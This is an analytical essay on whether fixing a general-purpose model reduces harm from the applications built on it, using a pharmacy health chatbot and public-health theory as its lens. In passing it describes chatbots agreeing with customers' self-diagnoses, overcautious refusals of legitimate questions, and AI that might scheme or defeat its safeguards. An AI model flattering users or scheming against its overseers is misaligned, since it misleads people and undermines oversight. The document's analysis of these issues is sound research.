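# Do model-level alignment interventions reduce the harms of deployed AI applications?

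## The claim, and where in an AI application harm can start

Most companies that offer an AI application did not train the model inside it. They take a general-purpose model from one of a few developers and build a product around it. Such a model can write, summarise, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An application's underlying model is the general-purpose model it is built on, as the model's developer released it.

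Many AI applications share a few underlying models, so a fix to one model could in principle reach every product that uses it. A model-level intervention is a change to the model's training data, training process or internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that is intended to make its behaviour safer. A system-level intervention is a safeguard around the model in one product, such as an instruction prompt, a filter, a permission limit or a human check. The question here is how far model-level interventions reduce deployment harm, meaning damage to people or institutions from an application in use, rather than bad outputs in a test.

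Health advice is a useful example because many people already get it from chatbots. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, as Tanatarova (2026) reports in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*. In one lawsuit, a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. In another, a Seattle family alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to a woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication.

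### One chatbot, from training data to customer

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a health chatbot on its website. As is common, the chatbot runs on another company's model.

The chatbot's model is first pretrained on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The resulting pretrained model has not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. It has absorbed whatever the text contained, including out-of-date dosages and folk remedies, and it is weak on subjects the text barely covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. A customer who asks in Amharic about taking diabetes tablets during a fast will probably get a worse answer than one who asks in English about Thanksgiving, and this problem arises before the pharmacy has made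 any decisions. The main model-level intervention at this stage is data filtering, in which the developer removes harmful or dangerous material before training so that the model learns less of it. Filtering does not fill gaps in the training data, such as the shortage of Amharic text.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product a company can sell. In training on human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the model is rewarded for the kind they prefer. In training on AI feedback, another model supplies the judgements. Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals to teach the model to decline similar requests. All of these methods can go wrong. If raters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, the model learns to agree with customers' self-diagnoses. Crude refusal training can produce a chatbot that won't discuss overdoses with a parent whose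 child has swallowed a handful of pills.

In the next step, adaptation, the pharmacy fits the model to its task through further training (fine-tuning), written instructions (prompting) or both. It might fine-tune on old customer-service chats, in which staff rarely told anyone to see a doctor, or instruct the chatbot to be brief and upbeat. Either could undo some of what the developer achieved. Carry-over is the fraction of a model-level improvement that remains in the finished application.

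The scaffold is the software around the adapted model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and a procedure to follow. If the scaffold fetches the wrong customer's prescriptions, or leaves out a blood thinner, even a well-behaved model will give bad advice because its information is wrong or incomplete. Such errors matter more as chatbots gain access to records. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Earlier that year, an independent safety analysis found that the company's ChatGPT Health did not always respond reliably to emergencies or suicidal thoughts, according to *ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the Austrian medical site Gesund.at. A test of this kind catches failures from any part of the application, but its results alone are not enough to determine whether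 the model, the instructions or the software was at fault.

Harm can also start with the organisation that deploys the application. The pharmacy decides where the chatbot appears, who reads its transcripts, and whether to close the weekend phone line now that customers can ask the chatbot instead. A chatbot that works as its makers intended can still do damage if it replaces a pharmacist who would have heard the slurred speech. Integration harm is harm from a system that works as intended but in a setting it does not suit. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a related case from hospitals. Epic, a maker of medical-records software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own validation and far worse on the wards. The tool was a statistical predictor with flaws of its own,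 so the case illustrates a fault that came to light only in use rather than pure integration harm.

The last place harm can start is with the customer. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He took sodium bromide for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. The output was bad, but the harm also depended on a reader who had some nutrition training, was willing to experiment on himself and had nobody nearby to object. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, though all left out things a patient would need to know. One person's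 trial of one question is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that developers can fix particular errors at the source. Such fixes don't address over-reliance, since people still trust wrong answers that sound fluent and confident.

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, sorts these remedies into control through training data, control through the model's weights or internal representations, and control through guardrails on a deployed system. It recommends combining them because each has characteristic failures when used alone. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety tests check isolated prompts and responses and leave out the user, the interface and the setting, so they reveal least about the scaffold, the organisation and the customer.

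### Three versions of the claim

People who say that fixing the model fixes the applications could mean any of three things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

- **Sufficiency:** once the model is fixed, its applications need no other safeguards.
- **Most of the harm:** the fix removes more than half of what goes wrong, and other measures deal with the remainder.
- **Cost:** the fix removes some harm, perhaps a modest share, more cheaply than the alternatives would.

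The sufficiency version is the easiest to refute, since one well-documented injury from a well-behaved model is enough. Few researchers explicitly defend it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda written by and for people who work on technical fixes, calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI. Testing the most-of-the-harm version requires measuring harm before and after the fix. Testing the cost version requires the same measurements, plus the expense of the fix and the loss of useful answers that the model no longer gives. The cost version is the easiest to defend, because a developer pays for a fix once and every application may get some of the benefit, so even a small effect could be worth the money.

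### A simple accounting

The international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes. A rough accounting for one application can start from the same place. Let N be the number of uses and p the share of uses in which the model behaves unsafely. Let h be the average harm when it does, and g the average harm when the model behaves as intended. Then

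total harm = N[ph + (1 − p)g].

People tend to forget the second term. It covers integration harm, such as the closed phone line, and the harm to a customer who reads a correct, cautious answer but still puts off seeing a doctor.

Suppose a model-level fix has strength e, the fraction of unsafe behaviour it removes when the developer tests the model, and carry-over t, the fraction of that strength that remains in the finished application. In the application, p then falls to p(1 − te). The example below uses the invented values N = 1,000,000, p = 1%, h = 1 and g = 0.005, and only the relations between them matter.

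| Case | p in the application | Harm from unsafe behaviour | Harm from intended behaviour | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 1% | 10,000 | 4,950 | 14,950 | – |
| e = 80%, t = 50% | 0.6% | 6,000 | 4,970 | 10,970 | 27% |
| e = 80%, t = 100% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 4,990 | 6,990 | 53% |
| e = 100%, t = 100% | 0% | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 67% |

A developer can accurately report an 80% improvement in the model while harm to the pharmacy's customers falls by only about 27%. Adaptation halves the improvement to 40%. The further drop to about 27% comes from g, because a third of the original harm never depended on unsafe behaviour.

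Even a perfect fix with full carry-over removes most of the harm only if g is smaller than ph/(1 + p), which is roughly ph when p is small. If p is 1%, a well-behaved use has to be about 100 times less harmful than an unsafe one. The condition gets harder to meet as models improve, and if p falls to 0.1%, a well-behaved use has to be about 1,000 times less harmful.

There are some real measurements of p. In a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2026, Rachel Draelos and colleagues had 16 physicians grade 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of GPT-4o's, as SmarterArticles reports in *The Unproven Cure* (2026). With p at 13.5% and the other invented figures unchanged, the same fix (80% strength, half carried over) would cut harm by about 39%, because unsafe behaviour would then account for nearly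 all of the total. But not every unsafe answer causes injury, since some readers ignore it, so a higher p from a study like this one probably goes with a lower h. There is much less evidence for h and g. SmarterArticles also describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots, which catalogued 22 types of harm and found that it remains unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy each occur and how they affect users.

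The formula treats several quantities as fixed when they can change. Severity depends on the setting. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records this as a point of consensus and gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but worse in the home of a person who needs assistance. A fix can also raise g if it makes the model refuse questions it should answer. In the invented case, an increase in g from 0.005 to about 0.009 would cancel the benefit. So would a 36% rise in N, if customers used the chatbot more because they had heard it was safer. N also counts the uses of only one application, so the formula leaves out harm that moves to a less restricted product (substitution).

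### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on the model. Its central example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or money. The text of a phishing email is ordinary. It mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click on a link, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never processes. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, belong where attackers use the outputs. In terms of the accounting, training cannot lower p for this kind of misuse without making the model less useful to everyone else, because the harmful and harmless requests are the same.

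They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They first included non-consensual intimate imagery as well, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. More importantly for the pharmacy, the essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias and accidents, and they exclude over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice altogether, remarking that to understand those harms "studying models makes sense". The essay is therefore weak support for dismissing model-level fixes to a health chatbot. Its point about missing context does apply, since a model that has not been told about a customer's kidney disease lacks context in much the same way as one that cannot see the phishing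 page. But the customer, unlike the attacker, has good reason to supply it.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment, that finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the titles suggest. They had already said that aligning models is not useless, and *AI as Normal Technology* credits it with reducing harmful and biased outputs and hindering casual attackers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) counts alignment as "only one part" of a broad set of defences. The remaining disagreement is about how many harms are like phishing and how many are like the bromide answer, and counting them would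 help more than further argument.

The disagreement is sharper over advanced AI that might act against its developers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor put the primary defence outside the model in this case too. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough. Both sides could be right about their own cases, since a pharmacy chatbot with a bad prompt has little in common with a system that works to defeat its safeguards.

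In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write as safety engineers. They call work on the general-purpose model upstream and work on a system in its context of use downstream, and ask what the people doing each could learn from each other. Engineers who assess a self-driving car start with the road layout, speed limits and weather, while model developers usually start with what the model can do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb.

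Developers could borrow from engineers the idea of a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. If the pharmacy's output filter runs on the same underlying model as its chatbot, a phrasing that gets past one may well get past the other, and the two safeguards then protect little better than one. Developers could also adopt the engineers' practice of counting harm from systems that work as intended, which is the g in the accounting. Engineers, in turn, need what developers know about their models' weaknesses, which is a good deal, when somebody fine-tunes a language model to plan voyages for an uncrewed ship.

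*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In it, Google DeepMind aimed to show that a model could not scheme, that is, secretly pursue its own aims. The reviewers could not establish whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. They also lacked a full account of which teams would use it and for what.

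## Fundamental-cause theory and whether a model is a fundamental cause

Anyone who claims that fixing a model fixes its applications is treating the model as a root cause. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed a theory of root causes in public health, fundamental-cause theory, to explain why poorer people keep dying younger even as the main diseases change. In the United States in 2005, the death rate among men aged 25 to 64 was 821 per 100,000 for those with fewer than 12 years of schooling and 249 for those with more than 12 (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010, *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities*). Similar gaps go back at least to the early nineteenth century, when the main causes of death were quite different.

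Poverty can keep making people ill after the original links between the two are largely removed. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) introduces fundamental-cause theory through a mistake by the sociologist Charles Kadushin. In 1964 he reasoned that poverty no longer affected health, because it had done so through bad sanitation and missed vaccinations, and public programmes had largely dealt with both. The old infections did decline dramatically, but the health gap between rich and poor persisted, and one study found it growing. Smoking, diet and exercise had replaced sanitation and vaccination as the links between poverty and disease.

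Their explanation is that money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful social connections protect people against whatever threatens health at the time. If the threat is cholera, a person with these resources can stay away from the infected district, and if it is heart disease, the same person can eat well and get the best treatment, as Phelan and Link (2015) put it. In the 2010 statement of the theory, a fundamental cause has four features:

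- It affects many diseases.
- It works through many risk factors.
- It involves access to resources that people can use to avoid risks, or to limit the damage once they are ill.
- Its link with health lasts because new mechanisms replace old ones.

The theory also depends on new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments continuing to appear. Link and Phelan accept that if none did, the gap would shrink as each known risk factor was blocked, and Kadushin would have been right.

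### Smoking as an example

Strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. Link later used decades of opinion polls to study how people responded to it, and Phelan and colleagues summarise the results. In 1954 most Americans had heard about the research, but only a minority believed it, and the educated were no more likely to believe it than anyone else. Smoking also depended little on education, and wealth did little to protect smokers who did not believe they were in danger.

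Over the next 45 years, the belief that smoking causes lung cancer spread, especially among the better educated, who became less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit. This produced a steep educational gradient in smoking, which linked low status to lung cancer in a way that had barely existed in 1954. The discovery saved lives but also made health more unequal, without anyone having to intend it.

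### Preventable and less preventable deaths

A persistent health gap is weak evidence for the theory, because the theory was proposed to explain that gap. A more demanding prediction is that status should matter less for deaths that nobody knows how to prevent, because money can't buy protection against them.

Phelan, Link and colleagues (2004), in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality*, tested fundamental-cause theory on 370,930 people whom a US study had followed for nine years. Two physician-epidemiologists rated how preventable each cause of death was. They rated lung cancer and ischaemic heart disease high, and brain cancer and arrhythmias low. As the theory predicts, socioeconomic status was more strongly associated with death from the more preventable causes.

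*Variations in the relation between education and cause-specific mortality* (Mackenbach, Kulhánová et al., 2015) made the same comparison in 19 European populations, with 18 preventable causes of death and six non-preventable ones. For each cause in each population, it calculated a relative risk, the age-adjusted death rate of people with little education divided by that of highly educated people. The median relative risks were as follows:

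| Causes of death | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable by behaviour change | 2.35 | 2.30 |
| Preventable by medical care | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Preventable by injury prevention | 1.94 | 1.40 |
| All preventable causes | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| Non-preventable causes | 1.53 | 1.43 |

These figures support the theory but leave a lot unexplained. Among men, low education was associated with 115% more deaths from a typical preventable cause and 53% more from a typical non-preventable one. The excess is thus nearly half as large even for causes where resources supposedly can't help. Misclassification may explain some of this, since the study counts stomach cancer as non-preventable although deaths from it have fallen considerably in many countries. Traits such as cognitive ability, which may affect both schooling and health, could explain some of the rest.

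There were exceptions. In the Spanish and Italian populations, the contrast between preventable and non-preventable causes was small or absent, despite large inequalities in resources. In Finland, Hungary and the Basque Country, highly educated women died of breast cancer more often than women with little education, probably because they were the first to have fewer children and have them later. Mackenbach and colleagues point out that the theory does not explain what happens when a new risk arrives, since new products and habits often reach richer or better-educated people first. This gap makes the theory harder to apply to chatbots.

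*Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* found no significant difference between inequality in deaths that health care can prevent and inequality in deaths from all causes. This comparison is less sensitive because deaths from all causes include the preventable ones.

In *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024) studied a setting where status brings few extra resources. They compared padres and brothers among 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. The padres had university degrees and mostly held leading positions, while the brothers worked as cooks, gardeners and gatekeepers. Both groups had the same living conditions, comparable food and equal access to medical care, and their survival did not differ significantly in any birth cohort. Men who join a monastery are not typical, and the study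 could have missed a small difference. But if higher-status people lived longer mainly because of traits that also help people get degrees, the padres should have outlived the brothers.

### Unequal health and total illness

The theory explains why health stays unequal, not how much illness there is in total, and inequality and total illness can move in opposite directions. Treatment and prevention of heart disease, lung cancer and colon cancer improved greatly in the late twentieth century. In an analysis that Phelan and colleagues describe, overall death rates from these diseases fell while the relative disadvantage of Black Americans and of people in poorer counties grew. The 2010 paper concludes that new interventions, even beneficial ones, are very likely to widen health inequalities, but that it would be "wrong-headed" to oppose medical progress for that reason.

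So the theory alone can't show that acting upstream in the social chain, on income or education, lowers total harm. It predicts that redistributing resources would narrow the gap, but whether total deaths would fall depends on how much people at the bottom gain and whether people at the top lose anything. The evidence from monks is mildly encouraging. Earlier research that Schmitz and colleagues cite found that monks outlive other men particularly because less educated monks do so well, while highly educated monks live about as long as highly educated men outside. Equality in the monastery seems to have come from longer lives for the less educated, although it also required vows of poverty, chastity and obedience.

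### The model against the four features

Link and Phelan's papers are about disease, so applying their features to an underlying model and judging how well it fits are both inferences by analogy. There are precedents for testing new candidates this way. Lorusso and Bacchini (2023) explain in *The indispensability of race in medicine* that Phelan and Link argued that racism is a fundamental cause by checking it against the four features. *Stigma as a Social Determinant of Health* derives five criteria from the theory to assess stigma. A candidate need not be social, either. In a footnote to the 1995 paper, Link and Phelan allow that the immune system might count as a biological fundamental cause, because it is a resource that protects against many diseases.

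A model easily meets the requirement that a fundamental cause affect many outcomes. The same model may run the pharmacy's health chatbot, a tutoring service and a program that screens job applicants, each of which can cause a different kind of harm. It also acts through many risk factors, including outdated facts, weak Amharic and a tendency to agree with customers' self-diagnoses.

The pharmacy's model does not meet the theory's resource criterion, because customers do not have more or less of it to use in keeping themselves safe. They rely instead on money for a private appointment, enough knowledge to find a dosage implausible, or a sister who is a nurse. Deployers also have protective resources, such as a testing budget, staff who can diagnose a failure, and the bargaining power to make a developer repair it. A large hospital group probably has all of these, while a three-person start-up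 probably doesn't. Access to a better model could count as a resource if a developer kept its most careful one for paying customers, but the underlying resource would then be money.

Whether the model meets the replacement requirement is an empirical question. Freese and Lutfey distinguish why status is associated with health in one population from why the association persists in populations where the causes of illness are different. For AI, the equivalent of that persistence would be applications built on model A staying more harmful than those built on model B, even after A's developer has repaired every fault that first explained the difference. That could happen if A's developer were careless and kept introducing new faults, but then the carelessness would be a better candidate for the fundamental cause than the model.

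Contaminated meat, another example in the 1995 paper, is a closer match for an AI model. Officials had told the public to cook poultry thoroughly and wash their cutting boards. These precautions are necessary only if contaminated meat reaches the shops, which Link and Phelan blamed on cuts in government inspection and deregulation of the industry. They used the case to illustrate an idea separate from fundamental causes, that researchers should ask what puts people "at risk of risks". The model corresponds to the meat, and advice to double-check a chatbot's answers corresponds to the advice about cutting boards. The commercial and political reasons for poor inspection come earlier in the causal chain.

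Deployers' incentives are therefore a rival candidate for the root cause. A company that earns more from longer conversations, or saves wages by closing a phone line, has a motive that outlasts any particular model. Like a model, an incentive is not strictly a protective resource, so it lacks that feature of a fundamental cause, but it fits the replacement feature better than a model does. Link and Phelan made a similar point about tobacco, complaining that talk of an individual bad habit draws attention away from a heavily advertised and highly profitable industry.

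Suppose the developer trains its model to stop endorsing customers' self-diagnoses. The pharmacy then trusts the chatbot more and closes its weekday phone line as well as the weekend one. The training removes one mechanism of harm and the closure adds another, as the theory would lead one to expect while products and uses keep changing. The theory predicts that customers and deployers with more resources will again fare better, not that the same amount of harm will return. The breast-cancer figures suggest that even this prediction could fail at first if well-off people are the earliest users.

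### Closing a mechanism can still cut total harm

The best reply to pessimism about model fixes is that vaccines and sanitation prevented a great deal of disease without closing the health gap. Link and Phelan accept this about health and say that tackling risks close to the disease can improve public health. The same could be true of chatbots, but this is again an inference.

Some mechanisms linking socioeconomic status to health also stop operating more or less permanently. When Jonas Salk's polio vaccine appeared, better-off Americans were more likely to get it, but the country soon distributed it widely and polio virtually disappeared there. The Pap test for cervical cancer dates from the 1940s, yet in 2010 Phelan and colleagues still described a prominent inequality in its use. They recommend measures that protect people automatically, such as air bags in cars or folic acid in grain,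 over advice to wear a seat belt or take a supplement.

A model-level fix works in a similar way if it carries over to the application. The pharmacy's customers get it without paying extra, reading a warning or knowing it exists. Advice to check with a doctor helps people who have a doctor most. So the theory does offer some support for model fixes as a way to deliver protection, though not to address the root cause.

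Total harm and inequality do not always rise and fall together. In an invented example, two groups of customers, one with a regular doctor and one without, each use the chatbot a million times a year.

| Stage | Injuries, with a doctor | Injuries, without a doctor | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2.0 |
| After the fix | 5 | 20 | 25 | 4.0 |
| After the phone line closes | 7 | 30 | 37 | 4.3 |

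The ratio between the groups worsens at every step, but total injuries end at 37, well below the original 60. The choice of measure also matters, because the difference between the groups first falls from 20 injuries to 15 and then rises to 23. The fix prevented 35 injuries, and the closed phone line brought back 12, about a third of that number. In general, if a fix prevents H injuries and new mechanisms bring back a share s of them, the net gain is H(1 − s), which is positive whenever s is below 1. The theory does not specify a value for s.

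A fix can also make outcomes more equal. If a harm falls mainly on disadvantaged people, they have the most to gain from its removal, even when better-off people get the remedy more easily. Phelan and colleagues call this a "give back" effect. Better answers to health questions in Amharic could be an example.

Experience with digital health services is less encouraging. In *Desperately Seeking Intersectionality in Digital Health Disparity Research*, Husain, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 27 papers on remote consultations, mainly by video, and 25 of them identified marked disparities between groups of patients. The papers usually proposed removing barriers one at a time, for instance with training or better equipment. Husain and colleagues think such solutions may be insufficient, and suggest fundamental-cause theory as one of three theories that might explain why. They did not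 test the theory, and most of the empirical studies they found were small and quickly done.

### What "upstream" means

McDermid, Jia and Habli call work on the general-purpose model upstream because it comes early in the supply chain that runs from developer to deployer to user. In the social chain of causes that Link and Phelan describe, the model is only partway up, because a customer's income and a deployer's incentives are further upstream.

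Public health has had similar trouble with the word "upstream". The metaphor became prominent through John McKinlay's story of a rescuer too busy pulling drowning people out of a river to see who is upstream pushing them in. In *Framing action to reduce health inequalities*, McMahon (2021) examined 24 articles that use it to argue for action. All of them rejected the usual focus on individual behaviour, but they proposed different alternatives. Four wanted measures for the whole population, such as regulation of industry, four wanted redistribution, and two wanted programmes that take account of social norms and power. The other 14 argued for ways of working, from political advocacy to a wider range of research methods. McMahon chose the articles as rich examples and read them without a second reader, so the counts show how varied the uses are but not how common each one is.

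McMahon also reports earlier criticisms of the metaphor. Krieger objected that it separates social causes from behavioural and biological ones, although they interact. Lundberg argued that McKinlay's story was about timing, or acting before people fall in, and that later writers had wrongly turned it into a contrast between large-scale and small-scale causes. Others complained that a river flows one way, so the metaphor leaves no room for feedback. This complaint applies to the pharmacy, where a safer model changes the company's staffing and the staffing changes how much harm the model's remaining mistakes do.

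According to several of the 24 articles, the policies thought most effective have the least research behind them, because narrow downstream measures are easier to test in controlled trials. This pattern may be reversed in AI, where the model is often easier to test. Researchers can run the same prompts before and after changing a model, but changing a company's incentives for an experiment is much harder. More evidence about models would therefore not show that models matter more.

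*Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* (Campbell, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) called for clearer definitions of "upstream" and four other popular approaches. It found that writers usually explained how an approach would improve health but were much vaguer about how it would reduce inequality. Its two examples of upstream action are a legal minimum price for alcohol and a trial in Barcelona that gave vulnerable households a minimum income. Only the income trial directly adds to people's resources. The minimum price is closer to fixing an AI model, because it changes a product for many buyers at once.

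### Evidence that would show replacement

To detect replacement, researchers would need to compare applications that switch to a repaired model on a known date with similar applications that do not. They would have to count harm in both groups by mechanism, including injuries that happen away from the chatbot because a phone line has closed. If replacement occurs, harm through the repaired fault should fall, and harm through other routes should then rise more in the applications that switched than in the others.

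The counts have to give the amount of harm from each source, because shares of the total can mislead. In the pharmacy accounting, all the harm that remained after a perfect fix came from intended behaviour, although the amount from that source had hardly changed. Anyone who saw only the shares might think a new problem had replaced the old one.

Researchers could adapt two of the health tests to AI. The first would sort AI failures by whether a deployer with enough money and expertise would have caught them. The theory predicts a wide gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced deployers for the catchable failures, and a narrower one for failures that nobody knew how to detect. The second, modelled on the smoking study, would take a fault that became public on a particular date and check whether a gap between the two groups opened afterwards. If deployers with large testing budgets did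 no better in either test, resources would be a poor candidate for the fundamental cause.

To separate the model's effect from that of deployers' incentives, researchers would need to compare companies that use the same model but make money differently, for example from longer conversations or from a flat fee. They could also study companies that change models but keep the same business. If harm depended mainly on the model, even as particular faults came and went, the model would be more plausible as a fundamental cause than its poor fit with the theory suggests. If harm depended mainly on the business, a developer could keep repairing the model, and prevent some injuries each time, without addressing the reason new ones appear.

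## Public health evidence on when acting at the source beats targeting

Fundamental-cause theory leaves open whether a fix at the source lowers total harm, so the best evidence comes from places where a government or a company tried one. The usual argument for trying comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) separates why one person falls ill from why one population has more illness than another. A study that explains the first can fail to explain the second. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so comparing Scottish heart patients with healthy Scots cannot show whether soft water is bad for the heart. A possible effect appeared only when researchers compared regions with different water. Similarly, comparing the users of several chatbots that all run on one model cannot show whether that model is harmful.

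Rose contrasted finding and protecting the people most likely to fall ill (a high-risk strategy) with lowering everyone's risk, usually by a small amount (a population strategy). For the pharmacy's chatbot, having a person check conversations that mention chest pain would be a high-risk strategy, and retraining the model would be a population strategy.

### Many people at small risk

A large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In the invented population below, 1,000 people have a 10% chance of falling ill and 99,000 have a 0.5% chance. A targeted measure halves the first group's risk, and a universal measure cuts everyone's risk by a fifth.

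| Group | People | Cases with no measure | Prevented by the targeted measure | Prevented by the universal measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 495 | 0 | 99 |
| Total | 100,000 | 595 | 50 | 119 |

The universal measure does less for each high-risk person but prevents more than twice as many cases. Even perfect protection of the high-risk group would leave 495 of the 595 cases. If that group accounts for a share c of all cases, a targeted measure that removes a fraction r of the group's risk prevents cr of the total. A universal measure that removes a fraction u of everyone's risk prevents more cases whenever u is greater than cr. Here c is about 17% and r is 50%, so a universal measure has to cut risk by about 8.4% to match the targeted one.

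Real diseases can follow this pattern. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a population sample with 29 years of follow-up. They found that most people at high risk did not develop dementia, and concluded that most future cases will arise in people at normal risk.

Targeting still has a lot going for it. In the invented population, the targeted measure prevents one case for every 20 people treated, and the universal measure one for every 840. If the cost per person were the same, the targeted measure would be 42 times cheaper per case prevented. (A model-level fix largely escapes this objection, since the developer pays for it only once.)

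Targeting can also prevent more cases in total. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, notes that targeting high-risk people can be more efficient when many cases arise among them. If the 1,000 people in the example had a 60% chance of illness, they would account for 600 of 1,095 cases. Halving their risk would prevent 300 cases, compared with 219 for the universal measure. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (2025) cites newborn screening for phenylketonuria as a success for targeting. Screening identifies the few babies who need a special diet, so the other babies' diets don't have to change.

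According to *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006), later readers tended to forget that Rose also had doubts about the population strategy. One doubt was that people would have little motivation to take part, since a measure that does a lot for a population may do almost nothing for any one person in it. The other was that a rare side effect can outweigh a small benefit when everyone is exposed to the measure. In the example, a side effect as bad as the disease would cancel the whole gain if it struck one person in 840. For a model-level fix, side effects matter more than motivation, because a fix that makes the model too cautious affects every user.

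### Who benefits from different kinds of measure

In *Are interventions to promote healthy eating equally effective for all?*, McGill, Anwar and colleagues (2015) looked for studies that reported results separately for richer and poorer people. They screened 31,887 articles and found only 36 such studies, which covered 47 interventions. For each intervention, they asked whether diets had improved more among poorer people, more among richer people, or about equally in both groups.

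| Type of measure | Narrowed inequality | No difference | Widened inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (taxes and subsidies) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Place (schools, workplaces and other settings) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Product (changing the food itself) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Promotion (mass-media campaigns) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Person (individual advice and education) | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Price measures most often narrowed inequality, and individual advice most often widened it. All four dietary counselling programmes did more for better-off people. McGill and colleagues argue that advice works only if people choose to change and keep it up, which is easier for those with more time and money, whereas a tax requires no such effort.

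The evidence on prices is much weaker than the table suggests. Of the 18 results on price interventions, 17 come from computer models of how shoppers would respond, and they depend heavily on what the modellers assumed about rich and poor households. The other comes from a randomised trial in the Netherlands, where a 50% tax on high-calorie foods narrowed the gap. By contrast, most of the results on individual advice come from randomised trials.

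Many of the studies also reported no test of statistical significance. Among the interventions with such a test, five of 13 price measures narrowed inequality and five of 13 advice programmes widened it. This contrast is in the same direction as before, but it is weak evidence.

Changing the product is the category closest to a model-level fix. The review found only one study in this category, on salt reduction in English food, and it showed no difference between social classes.

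*The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries* (Thomson, Hillier-Brown and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 29 systematic reviews, which together covered 150 relevant studies. The results were mixed. Immunisation policies and food subsidies reduced some inequalities, while 20 mph zones and low-emission zones seemed to increase them. One of the 29 reviews was McGill and colleagues', so the two papers' findings are not fully independent.

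The better evidence suggested that tobacco price rises neither widened nor narrowed inequality. This may be partly because poorer smokers were the most likely to look for ways to pay less. The finding counts against the theory that price measures favour the poor, since tobacco taxes are a standard example. Results for smoking bans in workplaces and other enclosed places were inconsistent. One review found that they widened inequality, another found no difference, and a third found some signs of benefit in deprived areas of New Zealand and Italy. Thomson and colleagues rated only four of the 29 reviews as high quality.

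A third review, *Intersectoral action for health equity* (Ndumbe-Eyoh and Moffatt, 2013), examined projects in which public health bodies worked with schools, housing agencies and other partners. The strongest effects came from downstream programmes, which improved disadvantaged people's access to care. In one programme in northern Manhattan, for example, the share of children who were up to date with their vaccinations rose from 46% to 80.5% in about a year. These findings seem at first to contradict the case for acting at the source.

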